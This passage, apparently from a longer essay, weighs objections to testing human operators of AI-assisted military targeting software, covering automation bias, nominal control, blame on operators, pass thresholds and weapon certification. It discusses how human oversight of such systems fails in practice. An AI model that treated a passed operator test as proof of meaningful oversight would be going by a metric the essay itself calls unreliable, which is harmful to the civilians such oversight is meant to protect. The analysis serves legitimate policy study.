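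Deciding whom soldiers may attack can also require this kind of thought. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance that Asaro cites, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. To apply these criteria to a man driving fuel to a rocket crew, a soldier has to understand what the driver intends and what the delivery will lead to.

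Recent writers have extended the argument to software that only advises commanders. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2026) argues that such software encourages them to treat proportionality as a calculation, when the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith. The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) thinks the mistake of treating legal judgement as calculation goes beyond software. *On the new demise of ethics* says that nobody intended the law of war as "a checklist that could be satisfied, or optimised", and that people who decide to kill must wrestle with their responsibility for it. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly criticises a model of war in which everything is calculable.

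Ramos, a combat veteran, makes a more practical version of the case in *We Shot the Wrong People* (October 2026). In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos would welcome software that points out contradictions in the evidence, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

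These arguments are a strong case against replacing operators with machines just because the machines score higher, but a weaker case against testing operators. Asaro says that a legitimate decision requires enough time to deliberate, suitable training, good information and accountability. He warns that a poorly trained person approving a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton", and testers are trying to identify such people. Dorsey also recommends training in which commanders compare the civilian harm they expected with the harm that occurred, and a tester could record the difference.

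Proportionality is harder to test because reasonable commanders disagree, but a team could score only the clear cases. It might ask ten experienced commanders and lawyers to judge 100 simulated attacks independently, then keep the ones that all ten considered excessive. An operator who approved several of those would be showing seriously flawed judgement. The test would not assess how operators handle attacks on which the experts disagreed.

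In Ramos's own case, as at Minab, the evidence was wrong. A better test could include cases like this and count how many operators look for another source.

If killing is permissible only when a person has taken its moral weight seriously, as Asaro and Schwarz believe, then even catching every error isn't evidence that operators have done so. Engineers can't fix this, so they should describe a passed test as evidence that operators catch errors, not as proof of appropriate human judgement.

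### Is the operator's control only nominal?

Schwarz has a second argument, which concerns what the technology does to the person using it. People usually think of a weapon as a neutral tool that its user controls. In Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the operator is instead one component of a system whose speed, categories and screens shape what the operator notices and considers. Schwarz identifies three limits on the operator:

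- Cognitive: people fall back on the automatic reasoning that Sharkey describes, and treat the computer's answer as authoritative.
- Epistemic: people often can't follow how the software reached its answer. One image classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. (Its makers had chosen the training pictures to produce this fault, so that they could test ways of exposing it.)
- Temporal: the main attraction of these systems is their speed, which shortens the time for thought.

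The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose work Schwarz draws on, explains why people give machines so much authority. We can't observe other people's intentions directly, so we infer them from how they behave. We do the same with machines whose workings we can't see, crediting them on partial evidence with intelligence and intentions they may not have.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, apply the argument to the Maven targeting system. They quote a report that its users could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" The rhythm is alarming, but the rate alone doesn't prove that the review was inadequate. It allows 45 seconds per target, more than the 28.8 seconds in the running example, and earlier checks may or may not have been thorough.

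Much of this objection is a prediction that testers can check. If the control is only nominal, operators should approve planted errors almost as readily as correct nominations, and their d′ should be close to zero. The experimental evidence is mixed. Skitka's students obeyed most of the wrong instructions, but the West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice. If the screen's design influences operators' decisions, engineers can also test different designs, as the Tomahawk researchers did before they removed the ranking of missiles.

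Supporters of the lifecycle view reply, as in the War on the Rocks article, that critics look for judgement in the wrong place. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define judgement throughout the engagement process. But planners and testers also work with software and screens, so Schwarz's argument applies to them too, even if they have more time.

Better tests cannot resolve the objection about how testers decide which answers are correct. Testers can confirm that a vehicle is a vegetable lorry by inspecting it, but whether a person is a correct target often depends on the military's own definition of an enemy. Dorsey describes "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked people because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without confirming who they were. If testers count everyone who fits the pattern as a correct target, an operator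 could score 100% by following it, and the test would not reveal that the pattern also fitted civilians such as wedding guests.

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman draws on growing evidence that American claims of precision and accuracy in counterterrorism strikes were false, and worries that Project Maven would automate those operations further. Suchman's chapter in Bächle and Bareis's later collection, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), extends the idea of meaningful human control beyond military operations to democratic governance. A country's government, courts and voters should decide whom it treats as an enemy, and testing operators at a console cannot settle that question.

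### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at a person's expense. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command. Operators who misread the situation received much of the blame.

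Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found a similar problem in civilian government. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. The policies can therefore make things worse by giving officials a false sense of security about faulty software and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

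Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) makes the same case about targeting software, arguing that the phrase "human in the loop" has led people to assume that whoever authorises an attack can also assess whether it is lawful, and that this assumption has helped the software spread. A metric could strengthen this false assumption, because a general who can say that every operator took at least 20 seconds has a better defence than one who can say only that an operator was present.

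A good test can have the opposite effect, because it can show before any accident that nobody could supervise the system. If 50 of 59 operators miss most of the errors, the fault is almost certainly in the design, whereas a single operator who misses them may need more training. Officials who field the system despite such a result will find it hard to blame whoever was on duty. Green's own remedy depends on this kind of evidence. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm and show that their form of human oversight works, and the public would review their case before they could adopt it.

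The threshold also shows that blaming one person can be unfair. The specimen test allows operators to approve 10% of wrong nominations, and each operator sees 35 wrong nominations per shift. If errors are independent, an operator who exactly meets the requirement has a $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5%, chance of completing a shift without a wrong approval. That operator will therefore approve at least one wrong target on about 39 shifts out of 40. Officials who accept that limit have accepted those errors, and a prosecutor should not treat one of them as proof of negligence.

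Engineers can't control how a military uses test results. After an accident, it could quote a passing score as evidence that the system was sound and that the operator must have been careless. It could also keep a failing score secret. Whether a metric helps a military avoid blame depends on who sees the results and who has to answer for them, and the test's designers don't make those political choices.

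### When a limit becomes permission

The US military has already used a number to control judgements about civilian deaths. Dorsey describes "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without more senior approval. The value was zero in some operations and reportedly 30 in others. Dorsey cites the lawyer Geoffrey Corn, who explains that these values were only meant to prompt commanders to refer a decision upwards, and did not define what was lawful. Dorsey argues that the values could nevertheless become an anchor, leading commanders to treat any number below the cut-off as normal. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

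This is a useful warning, though Dorsey doesn't measure how many decisions the values changed. A limit of 10% on wrong approvals could have the same effect. Operators who are missing 4% might relax, and designers who reach 9.9% might stop improving the screen. Better rules could reduce this danger, for example by requiring a programme to report every result in full, rather than only a pass, and to lower its limit whenever crews do better.

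The objection is more serious when the targets are people. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, note that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, and argue that there are limits to how far people should turn killing into a system. A pass mark is part of such a system. If the targets in the running example were people, an official who signed the specimen requirements would be accepting up to 35 mistaken deaths a day.

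Leaving out the number would not necessarily protect anyone. Lavender's operators reportedly had no such limit to meet, and a written limit would at least have given critics something to compare with the results.

A sensible reply is to decide what to prohibit before deciding what to test. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, would require at a minimum that a person approve each attack on people, even where there are no civilians, such as in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, where the South has deployed a sentry robot. The person could then check whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering. Testers could plant images of soldiers with their hands up to see whether operators notice them. Failing this test would be a reason not to deploy the weapon, but passing it would not override a ban.

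Campaigners who want a complete ban on weapons that target people could accept all this and still object. Governments negotiate bans partly on the basis of what seems controllable, and some might take a good score as evidence that a ban is unnecessary. A more accurate test would only give them more reason to trust the score.

### Does the law require human control?

Some lawyers make the opposite complaint, that the focus on the operator has no basis in the law of war. Jensen (2020), a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that people who fixate on the amount of human control disregard "the most important question", which is whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take precautions before an attack. Jensen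 reads it as prescribing an analysis without saying that a human must carry it out. A machine might one day do the analysis as well or better.

CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, reached a similar conclusion from recent US operations. It recommended that the Geneva talks shift their focus from processes such as human control to outcomes, by which it meant reducing mistaken attacks. Heller (2023) adds that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller expects that wars without human control would involve fewer unnecessary deaths.

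Jensen is right that no treaty specifies an amount of human control, and that states disagree about whether the law implies one. But those who think it does have a good argument in Article 57, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Red Cross takes this to mean that people must make judgements about the particular attack. Schwarz and Renic argue that the drafters had flawed human beings in mind. They also argue that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined machine, which is the reverse of the mistake he attributes to others.

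An engineer can test operators without settling this dispute. American policy requires appropriate human judgement even if the treaties don't. And if a military relies on an operator to stop unlawful attacks, how often the operator catches them affects the outcome that Jensen and CNA care about. The specimen test already measures outcomes, by counting the wrong targets operators approve and the right ones they reject. The objection is a good one against a minimum decision time, which measures only a process.

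It also raises a question that the specimen test omits, which is whether the system would do better with no operator at all.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Missy Cummings, whose Tomahawk research appears earlier, is a former US Navy fighter pilot. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in the magazine Technology and Society, Cummings argues that people should demand "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control.

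The article describes two attacks in which people made the decisions. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 contributing human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners used faulty maps and didn't catch the mistake in their review.

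In the first case, the pilots had to identify a moving target under time pressure, which people do badly. In the second, the target was a building, and the pilot who released the bomb could do little about a wrong address. Cummings concludes that for fixed targets, control is most meaningful when officials give final approval, and that a Tomahawk missile can then hit the building more accurately than a pilot can.

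Certification would have two layers. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers would certify that the weapon can identify and attack it better than a human could in similar circumstances, and is protected against hacking. Cummings would also end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents, so that industry shared the burden of proof.

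In 2019, Cummings did not think weapons using machine learning could pass certification. Image software had misidentified a school bus lying on its side, and engineers did not know how to predict such mistakes. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so that example may be out of date. But a certificate would still cover only the conditions and tricks that testers thought of.

The running example can be used to check the claim that human control can be worse than automation. Without an operator, the system would attack all 1,000 nominations, including the 50 wrong ones. An operator who rejects 30 wrong nominations and 28.5 right ones improves the result if a wrong attack is more than 0.95 times as bad as losing a real launcher, which nearly everyone would accept. An operator who rejects only 5 wrong nominations and 60 right ones improves the result only if a wrong attack is more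 than 12 times as bad. Some commanders would say that it is, and others would prefer to remove the operator. The calculation leaves out Asaro's moral objection, which would apply even if the operator made every result worse.

Certification would still require tests of human performance, because engineers can't show that a weapon does better than people without measuring how well people do with the same targets, time limits and disguises. Officials who certify targets can also rely too much on software or old records, as the Minab strike suggests. Cummings's proposal is therefore best seen as an addition to the specimen test. Testers should run the software both with and without operators, and officials should have to justify their choice between the two.

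### The case for a minimum standard

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, accepts that the phrase is vague and sees some benefit in that, because states that disagree about details can still support it. But a state could also interpret it in a way that weakens existing protections for civilians. Crootof therefore proposes that the law of war act as a floor, so that no interpretation of human control could require less than the law already does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a related case to Congress, based on operational risk, for a statutory floor on human involvement.

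A legal minimum does not give engineers a number, but it means they only have to identify arrangements that are clearly inadequate, which is much easier than defining the ideal amount of judgement for every weapon. They also have to know what the person is there to do. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Oslo peace institute PRIO, criticises calls for human control or judgement that don't distinguish between the purposes and types of human involvement. An operator who must catch mislabelled vehicles needs a different minimum from one who must judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive.

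The engineers' best answer to the critics is that an imperfect test can still expose failure. If operators approve 40 of 50 planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones, we can be fairly sure that they aren't supervising the software, however judgement is defined. If they catch 48, we learn much less, because they may still miss real errors.

That answer is weaker if the test results encourage officials to field more crews. Suppose that 20 of 100 crews approve nearly everything, and that a weak test fails half of these and also 8 of the 80 good crews. If the military fields only the crews that pass, it will have 82, of which 10 are unsafe, which is better than fielding 20 unsafe crews. But if the results reassure officials so much that they double the size of the programme, they will field 164 crews, including 20 unsafe ones, as many as they would have fielded without the test.

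A minimum standard should therefore state what a pass does not authorise, such as using the software in a new setting or against people.
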